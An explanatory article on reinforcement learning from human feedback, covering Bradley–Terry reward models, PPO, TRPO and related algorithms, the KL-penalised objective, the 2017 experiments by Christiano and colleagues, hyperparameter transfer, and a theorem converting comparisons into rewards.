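# Using standard reinforcement learning algorithms with reward models learned from human feedback

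## How a reward is learned from comparisons and used to train a policy

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In a video game the reward can be the score, but nobody has a comparable formula for how good a summary of an article is, or how well a robot clears a table without breaking anything. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two attempts is better, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the network's output serves as the reward. Researchers designed the standard algorithms for a given reward that is correct and unchanging, whereas the network's output is an estimate. Whether the same algorithms still work with this estimate, at the same settings, depends on a few assumptions that are easy to miss.

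### The standard problem

A reinforcement learning problem has a set of states, which are snapshots of the environment, and a set of actions. The policy is the rule for choosing among the actions: in each state $s$ it gives every action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. At step $t$ the policy acts, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward $r_t$ comes back. Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards from that step on, with later ones counting for less:

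$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the time horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) presents the textbook version, in which the reward is part of the environment and one function gives the probability of each next state and reward together. In learning from human feedback, the environment does not provide the reward.

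A language model fits the same scheme, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his course on RLHF. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment only appends that token to the text. An episode is one prompt and one response. There is usually a single reward for the whole response, given at the end, and the discount is usually 1.

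### The training loop

Most later work follows the loop of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It keeps two networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes update them:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person. Each such query shows two clips of one or two seconds. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to judge.
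3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far.

The processes run at the same time. A person compares clips from the policy, the reward model is refitted to those comparisons, and the policy trains on the refitted model, so its reward changes during training.

A person could in principle score every step directly, but a policy may need thousands of hours of experience. A reward model trained on a few hours of human judgement can score all of it. Christiano and colleagues asked people which clip was better rather than how good each one was, because they found that people compare far more consistently than they score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that text is also hard to score consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in synthetic tests.

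Feedback that arrives during training, as in this loop, is called online. Language-model projects can also use offline feedback, collecting all the comparisons before training the policy and fitting the reward model only once. Ziegler and colleagues tried both, and in their online runs they retrained the reward model 19 times after the policy had started to learn.

Experimenters often replace the person with a simulated teacher, a program that uses a known reward to answer queries, so that they can measure how much true reward the trained policy earns. For language models, no true reward exists, but a large reward model can stand in for the human while a smaller one is trained to imitate it, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

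### From comparisons to numbers

To learn a reward from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

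Chess ratings work in a similar way: the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

If the rewards in the first clip add up to 2 and those in the second to 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers the first, since $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. Adding 100 to both sums leaves their difference, and therefore the prediction, unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish these two rewards. More generally, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) state in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the data determine a unique reward function only after someone fixes the reward of a reference action.

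Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(R_{\text{preferred}} - R_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Fitting adjusts the two sums in proportion to the probability the model gave to the clip the person didn't pick. Picking the first clip therefore pushes the sums slightly further apart, while picking the second pulls them together almost three times as strongly. When a person calls two clips equal, Christiano and colleagues give each clip a weight of one half in the loss.

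Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by supposing that a person perceives each option's reward plus some random noise. The formula holds exactly if the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Real labellers may not behave this way. A tired labeller will sometimes press the wrong key on an obvious pair, which the formula treats as nearly impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that labellers choose at random 10% of the time. This assumption lowers the 73% above to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, so that no single mistake can dominate the fit.

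The system also trains an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. The reward is the average of their normalised outputs, and their disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and sends the person the pairs on which the models disagree most.

### The algorithms that recur

The algorithms below differ mainly in how they judge an action and in whether they reuse old data. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest. It runs the policy, records the return that followed each action, and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

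$$\big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient on the right is the change that would make the action more likely, and the term in brackets sets the size and sign of the update. Methods of this form are called policy-gradient methods. The baseline $b$ is any number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it removes much of the noise without changing the average update. For example, if the policy averages a return of 12 from some state, an action that returns 10 should be chosen less often there.

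The critic, or value function, is a network that learns to predict the policy's average return from a given state. An action's advantage is its expected return minus that average. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which trains the policy and critic together on many copies of the environment at once. To estimate the advantage, A3C adds up the rewards from a few steps, adds the critic's estimate of the remaining return, and subtracts the critic's prediction for the starting state. A2C is the version in which the copies update synchronously. Both add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out, because without it the policy tended to settle too early on a mediocre course of action.

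A single noisy batch can still make a policy much worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced TRPO, which limits how far the policy may move in one update, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log (p/q)]$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $p$ puts more probability where $q$ has little. Within this limit, called the trust region, TRPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

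PPO gets a similar effect more cheaply. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, so the algorithm can safely make several passes over the same batch. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while setting no limit averaged −0.39.

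REINFORCE, A2C, TRPO and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from fresh data produced by the current policy, or one a few updates older, and then discard it. SAC, or soft actor-critic, is off-policy. It stores every step in a replay memory (the state, the action, the reward at the time and the next state) and trains on random samples, including steps that much older policies took. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) aims to avoid the need to collect new samples for nearly every update. SAC's critic predicts the return of each action in each state, and the policy learns to favour actions with high predicted returns. SAC also makes entropy part of the objective itself, so the policy maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy at every step, where the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward.

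### The objective for language models

A language model already writes fluent text before reinforcement learning begins, and the aim is to improve it without losing that. The usual objective therefore subtracts a KL penalty from the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for departing from it. TRPO's limit uses the same divergence but compares the policy with its own previous version, so many small steps can take the policy arbitrarily far from where it started, whereas the penalty always pulls it back there. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy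 bonus, keeps the text coherent, and holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is valid.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the name exponential tilt for it. To prove that it is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put this into the objective. The reference policy cancels, leaving

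$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats this shortfall as the policy's regret.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 2 and 1, then at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time, the same figure as in the Bradley–Terry example and for the same reason. This rises above 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$ and falls to 52% at $\beta = 10$. If the reference policy instead gave the better response only 1% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would give it 2.7% of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards again changes none of these probabilities,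 because $Z$ grows by the same factor as the terms it divides. For real prompts, nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible response, so projects approximate the optimal policy by sampling responses and running PPO or a related algorithm.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, think that training with a KL penalty is hardly reinforcement learning any more. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward perfectly captured human preference. With the penalty, the optimal policy has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They conclude that the penalty, rather than reward maximisation, accounts for the method's success. They may be right about the best way to think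 of the objective, but the algorithms do not depend on that interpretation. One can include the penalty in the reward by using $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one depends on the policy itself, but the extra gradient term this creates averages to zero, so a policy-gradient algorithm can use it without modification.

### The substitution claim

Once the reward model has scored every step, Christiano and colleagues wrote, "we are left with a traditional reinforcement learning problem", and any algorithm that suits the domain will do. The predicted reward replaces the missing one. Work on language models adopted this idea almost word for word. *RLCD* feeds its preference scores to PPO "or any other reinforcement learning algorithm". *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives one objective for rewards from human preferences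 and rewards from automatic checks of correctness, where only the source of the reward differs.

Using standard reinforcement learning algorithms with a learned reward model is convenient because researchers can reuse decades of algorithms and tuned settings. The claim that these algorithms work with learned rewards holds fully only if five conditions are met.

1. The reward's scale and zero carry meaning. The entropy bonus and $\beta$ both trade reward against something else, so doubling every reward halves their weight, and the comparisons leave the zero open.
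2. The time horizon is known. The Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards in a clip of a second or two without any discount. The algorithm then applies a discount over a whole episode, often one that somebody chose for a different reward.
3. The reward stays fixed. A critic's predictions and SAC's replay memory both rest on past rewards, and each refit of the reward model puts them out of date.
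4. Seeking reward also gathers the right feedback. The clips that people compare come from the policy's own behaviour, so the reward model gets no comparisons of anything the policy never tries.
5. The reward model is accurate wherever the policy goes. People judged the behaviour of earlier policies, and training moves the current one towards whatever scores highly, whether the score is right or an error of the model.

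## The first large test with nearly unchanged settings

The belief that ordinary settings carry over to a learned reward goes back to experiments that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2017 on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Each task has its own reward, which the experimenters hid from the policy and used to measure its performance. The policy had to learn from comparisons alone. The experimenters started with settings that already worked well with true rewards and reported changing only one.

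### The settings and the one change

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used A2C for the Atari games with its standard settings, including an entropy bonus of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99. For the robots, it used TRPO with a discount of 0.995. The only change was an entropy bonus added to TRPO, set to 0.001 for the Swimmer task and 0.01 for the others.

TRPO normally relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring. Small updates leave the policy random for a while, which is usually long enough to find good behaviour when the reward is fixed. If the reward changes after the policy has become nearly deterministic, the policy will rarely take the actions that score well under the new reward. An entropy bonus can prevent this by keeping the policy random, and A2C already had one.

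| | Atari games | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A2C | TRPO |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (standard) | 0.01, or 0.001 on Swimmer (added) |
| Discount | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Standard deviation of the learned reward | 0.05 | 1 |
| Length of a clip | 25 steps | 15 to 60 steps |
| Human comparisons | 5,500 | 700 |
| Share of comparisons from an untrained policy | 500 in total | 25% |

### Results on robots and games

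On average, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well on the robot tasks as training on the true reward, but runs with a learned reward were less stable and varied more. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour of work.

The experimenters also used a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the simulated teacher's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where they worked clearly better. The instructions for that task told people to look first at whether the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint for learning to walk.

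Policies trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it also rewarded the behaviour that usually leads up to a true reward. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the relative scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus might explain the difference. They say they added the bonus when learning from the reward model, so the runs on the true reward probably didn't have it. If so, the two sets of runs differed in more than their reward, and the small advantage is weak evidence that learned rewards are better.

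The Atari results were more mixed:

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The simulated teacher matched it or came close with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | The simulated teacher came near it, but learning was slower |
| Qbert | The simulated teacher came near it slowly; with human comparisons the policy never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The simulated teacher never matched it, though the policy improved a lot |
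| Enduro | Human comparisons beat it |

In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random almost never overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the true reward. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the short clips may have been confusing to judge. On most of the other games, human comparisons did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.

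Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the results with simulated feedback average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Because the runs varied so much, the human-feedback result on any one game is weak evidence. The overall pattern is more convincing, especially since people saw so little of what the policies did. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the 50 million in a run.

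The same parameters also worked on tasks that had no reward function. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright each time. With 800, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. These tasks may be the best argument for default settings, because researchers have no true reward to use in choosing better ones.

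### Was it really only one change?

Christiano and colleagues made several other changes, which they don't count as changes to the algorithm's settings:

- **Normalised rewards.** They shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, since comparisons determine neither the zero nor a useful scale.
- **Fixed-length episodes.** A robot task normally ends when the robot falls over, which tells the policy something about the goal even when the reward is hidden. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the policy had to learn about from comparisons. On Atari they withheld the signals for a lost life and the end of a game.
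- **Comparisons from a random policy.** Before training began, they collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour on each Atari game, and a quarter of all comparisons on each robot task.
- **A pretrained reward model.** On Atari they fitted the reward model for 200 passes over those first comparisons before the policy started to learn. Otherwise the policy might learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover.
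- **A declining labelling rate.** They asked for most comparisons early on. On the robot tasks the rate after $T$ frames was proportional to $2{,}000{,}000/(T + 2{,}000{,}000)$, so it had halved after two million frames and fallen to a tenth after 18 million.
- **A limited memory for labels.** On Atari the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would still carry enough weight once the policy's behaviour had changed.

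Most of these concern the task or the reward model, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a count of reinforcement learning settings, but the rescaling is harder to leave out. For Atari the experimenters chose a standard deviation of 0.05, and they say that adjusting the learning rate and the entropy bonus would have been equivalent. With a standard deviation of 1, the rewards would have been 20 times as large, and the entropy bonus would have had to rise from 0.01 to 0.2 to keep the same weight. The standard settings worked on Atari partly because the experimenters had scaled the reward to suit them. The phrase "only one hyperparameter" correctly counts the settings they edited but understates how much they adapted.

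Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that any standard algorithm could work with a learned reward, but that there are difficulties because the reward changes during training and the early reward models are inaccurate. They conclude that conventional algorithms work anyway, "with little to no modification", which is a fair reading of the results. But they also write that Christiano and colleagues applied policy-gradient methods "without any modifications", which overlooks their change to the entropy bonus.

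An independent reproduction gives some idea of which of the surrounding changes matter. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a side project that took eight months instead of the expected three. Rahtz's code, *learning from human preferences*, learned Pong from simulated comparisons and learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human ones. It did so with a constant labelling rate and without an ensemble or the original scheme for regularising the reward model. It kept the normalised rewards, the 500 initial comparisons and the pretraining, but Rahtz didn't test whether these were necessary.

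His training failed for a couple of months because of a problem with normalising rewards and pixel data, though the reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout. Another time, he corrected a mistake in the reward model's dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The accuracy looked the same, but the policy stopped learning. A reward model can evidently predict comparisons well and still produce rewards that a policy can't learn from.

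### What happened when parts were removed

Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their system one at a time, using simulated comparisons throughout. In the most important test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It played extremely long rallies that kept repeating the same sequence of moves.

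An untrained Pong policy misses the ball most of the time and rarely wins a point, so comparisons of its behaviour contain plenty of information about losing points and very little about winning them. A reward model fitted to these comparisons captures only the part of the true reward that concerns losing points, and a policy can maximise it by keeping a rally going forever. If comparisons kept arriving during training, someone would sooner or later see a rally next to a clip in which the policy scores, and prefer the second. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the policy learns. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm's settings would not have helped much, because the reward model lacked information about winning points.

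Their other tests had less dramatic results:

- Choosing the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most made performance worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs in early experiments.
- On the robot tasks, comparing single steps worked much worse than comparing clips. A longer clip taught the reward model more per comparison, though less per frame.
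- Fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each clip, instead of to comparisons, worked much worse on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, where they had clipped the true rewards so that little more than the sign remained, neither method was consistently better.

None of these tests varied the entropy bonus, the discount or the reward scale. The experiments therefore show that near-standard settings can work with a learned reward, but not that those settings are close to the best ones or that the one reported change was necessary.

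### How well defaults transfer when the reward is true

Default settings don't work perfectly even with true rewards, so it would be unfair to expect them to do so with learned ones. A policy that learns from a reward model faces a slightly different task from one that learns from the game's score, and moving settings from one task to another often reduces performance.

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied 12 hyperparameters, such as the batch size and the discount, for two closely related algorithms in about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values by final performance and checked how far each value's rank moved when the algorithm, the amount of training or the game changed. The rankings mostly held between the two algorithms but mostly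 didn't hold when training went from 100,000 steps to 40 million frames. They were least consistent from one game to another. For example, the batch sizes that worked best on Kangaroo could be the worst on Gopher.

Hyperparameter settings can also decide which algorithm looks better. In 2019, a new method called SimPLe beat the leading algorithm, Rainbow, in a test that allowed only 100,000 steps. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for the shorter test, and it beat SimPLe. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites this and similar cases as evidence that performance often depends more on hyperparameters than on an algorithm's mathematical properties.

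The two algorithms in the 2024 study are value-based, meaning that they learn the expected return of each action and usually take the best one. Christiano and colleagues used policy-gradient methods, so the details may not carry over. But a much larger and newer study of other algorithms points the same way. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. On their scale a random policy scores 0, and the policy that produced the data scores 1. They compared three ways of choosing settings for six algorithms on 25 environments:

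| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Defaults of a standard software library | 0.47 |
| Typical good values from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 |

Better defaults recovered about half of what full tuning gained. They couldn't easily recover the rest because the most important hyperparameter and its best value often changed between environments. These policies learned from stored data rather than by acting in the environment, so the results don't directly show how much A2C or TRPO would lose without full tuning.

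Some tasks are also much less sensitive to settings than others. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) reports that performance on HalfCheetah depends heavily on the settings, while performance on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task, stays stable across most of their range. Christiano and colleagues used versions of both, and success with default settings is less impressive on the pendulum than on HalfCheetah. Sensitivity also varies between algorithms. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which used small tasks from the game Agar.io, found no setting that was robust on all of them, but one value-based algorithm, DQN, lost little performance when its settings were moved between tasks. That study could run each setting only three times.

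Normalisation doesn't always help settings transfer. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined several ways of normalising advantages and found that they improved performance but also made it more sensitive to the other hyperparameters.

Later work on learning from comparisons relied less on default settings. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO in place of A2C and TRPO, and tuned every hyperparameter separately for each environment. They used a clipping range of 0.4, twice the value that had done best in the original PPO experiments. They also set the entropy bonus to zero, though it was the one setting Christiano and colleagues had thought it necessary to add. However, they had first trained the policy to visit as many different states as possible, before it saw any learned reward, and this may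 have served the same purpose as the bonus. They also tested the declining labelling rate, using SAC and a simulated teacher, and found no big gain over a constant rate in most environments.

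## The proof that comparisons can be converted into rewards

Experiments on 15 tasks can't tell anyone whether a standard algorithm will work with a learned reward on the next task. A proof can, if its premises hold there. Theorists were pessimistic at first. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) calls learning from preferences much harder than learning from rewards, because most efficient algorithms need the reward of each step and a comparison depends only on the sums over two whole trajectories. (A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.)

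Wang, Liu and Jin came to nearly the opposite view in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). They proved that a program can convert comparisons into numerical rewards accurate enough for an existing algorithm to learn with no more experience than it would need with the true reward. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims had found similar conversions for bandits, problems where each episode is a single choice, in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014).

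### The preference-to-reward interface

The program sits between the learning algorithm and the people who compare. It starts with a class of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. It also runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, $\tau_0$, as a fixed point of comparison. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory $\tau$, the interface works as follows:

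1. It computes how much better than $\tau_0$ each remaining candidate rates $\tau$. If the candidates agree to within $2\epsilon_0$, it returns the figure from any one of them, and nobody has to compare anything.
2. If they disagree, it sends the pair $\tau$ and $\tau_0$ to people $m$ times and records the share of answers that favour $\tau$.
3. It inverts the link function $\sigma$, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 73% becomes a reward of 1.
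4. It returns that number and discards every candidate that fits the numbers measured so far too poorly.

Suppose the candidate reward functions all give a robot a fixed reward per plate washed and differ only in the size of that reward. One careful measurement of a trajectory with many plates gives a close estimate of the reward per plate, and the interface can then label most later trajectories by counting plates. It also stores every reward it returns, so the same trajectory always gets the same reward.

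### What the theorem guarantees

Take an algorithm that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after $C(\epsilon)$ episodes, even if every reward it receives is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues states that, with high probability, the same algorithm with the interface finds such a policy using

$$C(\epsilon)\ \text{episodes} \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}\right)\ \text{comparisons}.$$

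Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The eluder dimension $d$ measures the complexity of the reward class. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier ones but disagree on that one. If the rewards are weighted sums of $k$ known features, $d$ is roughly $k$.

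The proof has three parts:

- **Measured rewards are accurate.** The share of answers from $m$ comparisons lies within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the true probability. Since the slope is at least $\alpha$, the resulting error in the reward is at most $1/\alpha$ times as large.
- **The true reward function is never discarded.** It fits the measurements, because they are accurate. So when all the remaining candidates agree on a trajectory, they also agree with the true reward. Every label is therefore within $2\epsilon_0$ of the truth, and setting $\epsilon_0 = g(\epsilon)/2$ keeps the error within what the algorithm tolerates.
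- **Few trajectories need measuring.** People compare a trajectory only when candidates that fit all the earlier measurements disagree about it. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most $d$ times.

The errors of up to $d$ measurements add up, so each must be accurate to within about $\epsilon_0/\sqrt{d}$. This takes on the order of $d/(\alpha^2 g^2)$ comparisons per trajectory, and multiplying by $d$ trajectories gives the formula.

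The number of episodes doesn't appear in the second bound, so at a given tolerance an algorithm that trains ten times as long needs no more human answers. If people instead compared every trajectory the algorithm produced, they would have more work the longer it trained, and training would have to pause for their answers.

Even so, the number of comparisons can be very large. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, where people compare single actions, the bounds are about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons. With 1,000 state-action pairs, ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, that is about 2,600 comparisons per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewriting the base algorithm can help. Wang and colleagues did this for an algorithm called OMLE and reduced the dependence on the complexity of the reward class from cubic to linear.

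### How strict the premises are

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes the conversion as possible "under suitable conditions". Some of these conditions are hard to meet.

The theorem requires the reward class to have a small eluder dimension, but reward models are usually neural networks, which can have a very large one. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that even for one-layer networks with ReLU activation, the dimension grows at least as fast as $\epsilon^{-(k-1)}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy. With ten inputs and an accuracy of 0.1, this is a billion, up to a constant factor. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) point out that the eluder dimension can be far too pessimistic, and that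 a different algorithm does better for a single ReLU neuron. So the theorem gives no useful guarantee for neural reward models, though they may need far fewer than a billion measurements.

The base algorithm must also tolerate small errors in its rewards. When the states and actions fit in a table, any algorithm with a guarantee tolerates errors of $\epsilon/(4H)$. For other algorithms, Wang and colleagues give a general conversion that replaces each reward with a coin flip between $+2H$ and $-2H$, weighted so that its average equals the original reward. An error of $1/C$ in the reward then changes the coin's probabilities so little that $C$ episodes look almost the same as before. But with a tolerance of $1/C$, the number of comparisons becomes $d^2C^2/\alpha^2$. This grows with the square of the length of training, so the theorem loses its main attraction unless the algorithm already has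 a better tolerance.

The proof also assumes that the $m$ answers about one pair are independent. Even where the logistic curve is steepest, it takes about 1,500 answers to measure a reward difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for a whole Atari game. A person asked about the same pair 1,500 times will mostly repeat their first answer, so the interface would need many people who all share the same reward function.

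### Why the link function must be known and sloped

The interface can invert the link function only if the function is known. Wang and colleagues show with a small example that this knowledge is necessary. In a task with three possible outcomes, people prefer the first to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The logistic link fits these figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A different link, steep near zero and flatter beyond 0.3, fits them just as well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

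Now let the policy choose between a safe action, which always leads to the second outcome, and a gamble, which leads to the first outcome 61% of the time and to the third 39% of the time. The gamble averages −0.02 under the logistic rewards, so the safe action is better. Under the other rewards it averages +0.005, so the gamble is better. No number of comparisons between outcomes can decide which is right. (The paper prints the 61% and 39% the other way round, which makes the safe action better in both cases. The argument works once they are swapped.)

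Suppose instead that people never make mistakes, and always prefer the first outcome to the second and the second to the third. The link is then a step function, flat everywhere except for a jump at zero. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit their answers perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. With the first set of rewards, a gamble with equal chances of the first and third outcomes is worse than the second outcome, but with the other set it is better. Perfectly consistent answers are therefore enough to infer the order of the outcomes, but not the distances between them. The method depends on people being inconsistent, and more so when two options are closer in value.

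*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids having to know the link by changing what people compare. The algorithm slightly changes the policy's parameters in a random direction, runs the old and new policies, and shows people a batch of trajectories from each. A majority vote over many queries decides whether to move the parameters in that direction or the opposite one. In the example, people would compare a batch of gambles with a batch of safe outcomes. As long as more reward makes a batch more likely to win, the majority vote would show which option has the higher average reward.

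This requires people to judge the average quality of a batch, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may do this inaccurately when the batch is large. Their guarantee is also weaker, because it only ensures that the algorithm approaches a policy that small changes to its parameters cannot noticeably improve. Such a policy may be far from the best one.

### The price of large reward differences

Knowing the link doesn't help much where it is nearly flat. The slope of the logistic function at $x$ is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which shrinks by a factor of almost $e$ for each unit of reward difference once $x$ is large. The number of comparisons in the theorem is proportional to $1/\alpha^2$:

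| Largest reward difference | How often people prefer the worse option | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26 |
| 2 | 12% | 91 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 500,000,000 |

If one trajectory is better than $\tau_0$ by 9 and another by 10, people will prefer $\tau_0$ to the first about once in 8,000 comparisons and to the second about once in 22,000. A few hundred answers about each would almost certainly be unanimous. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives the same warning for rewards between −5 and 5, where $1/\alpha$ already exceeds 22,000.

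The factor of $1/\alpha^2$ is somewhat larger than necessary because the bound behind it doesn't account for how little noise there is in nearly unanimous answers. Accounting for this would reduce the factor to about $1/\alpha$. But if people sometimes press the wrong key, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, some noise always remains and the factor is again $1/\alpha^2$.

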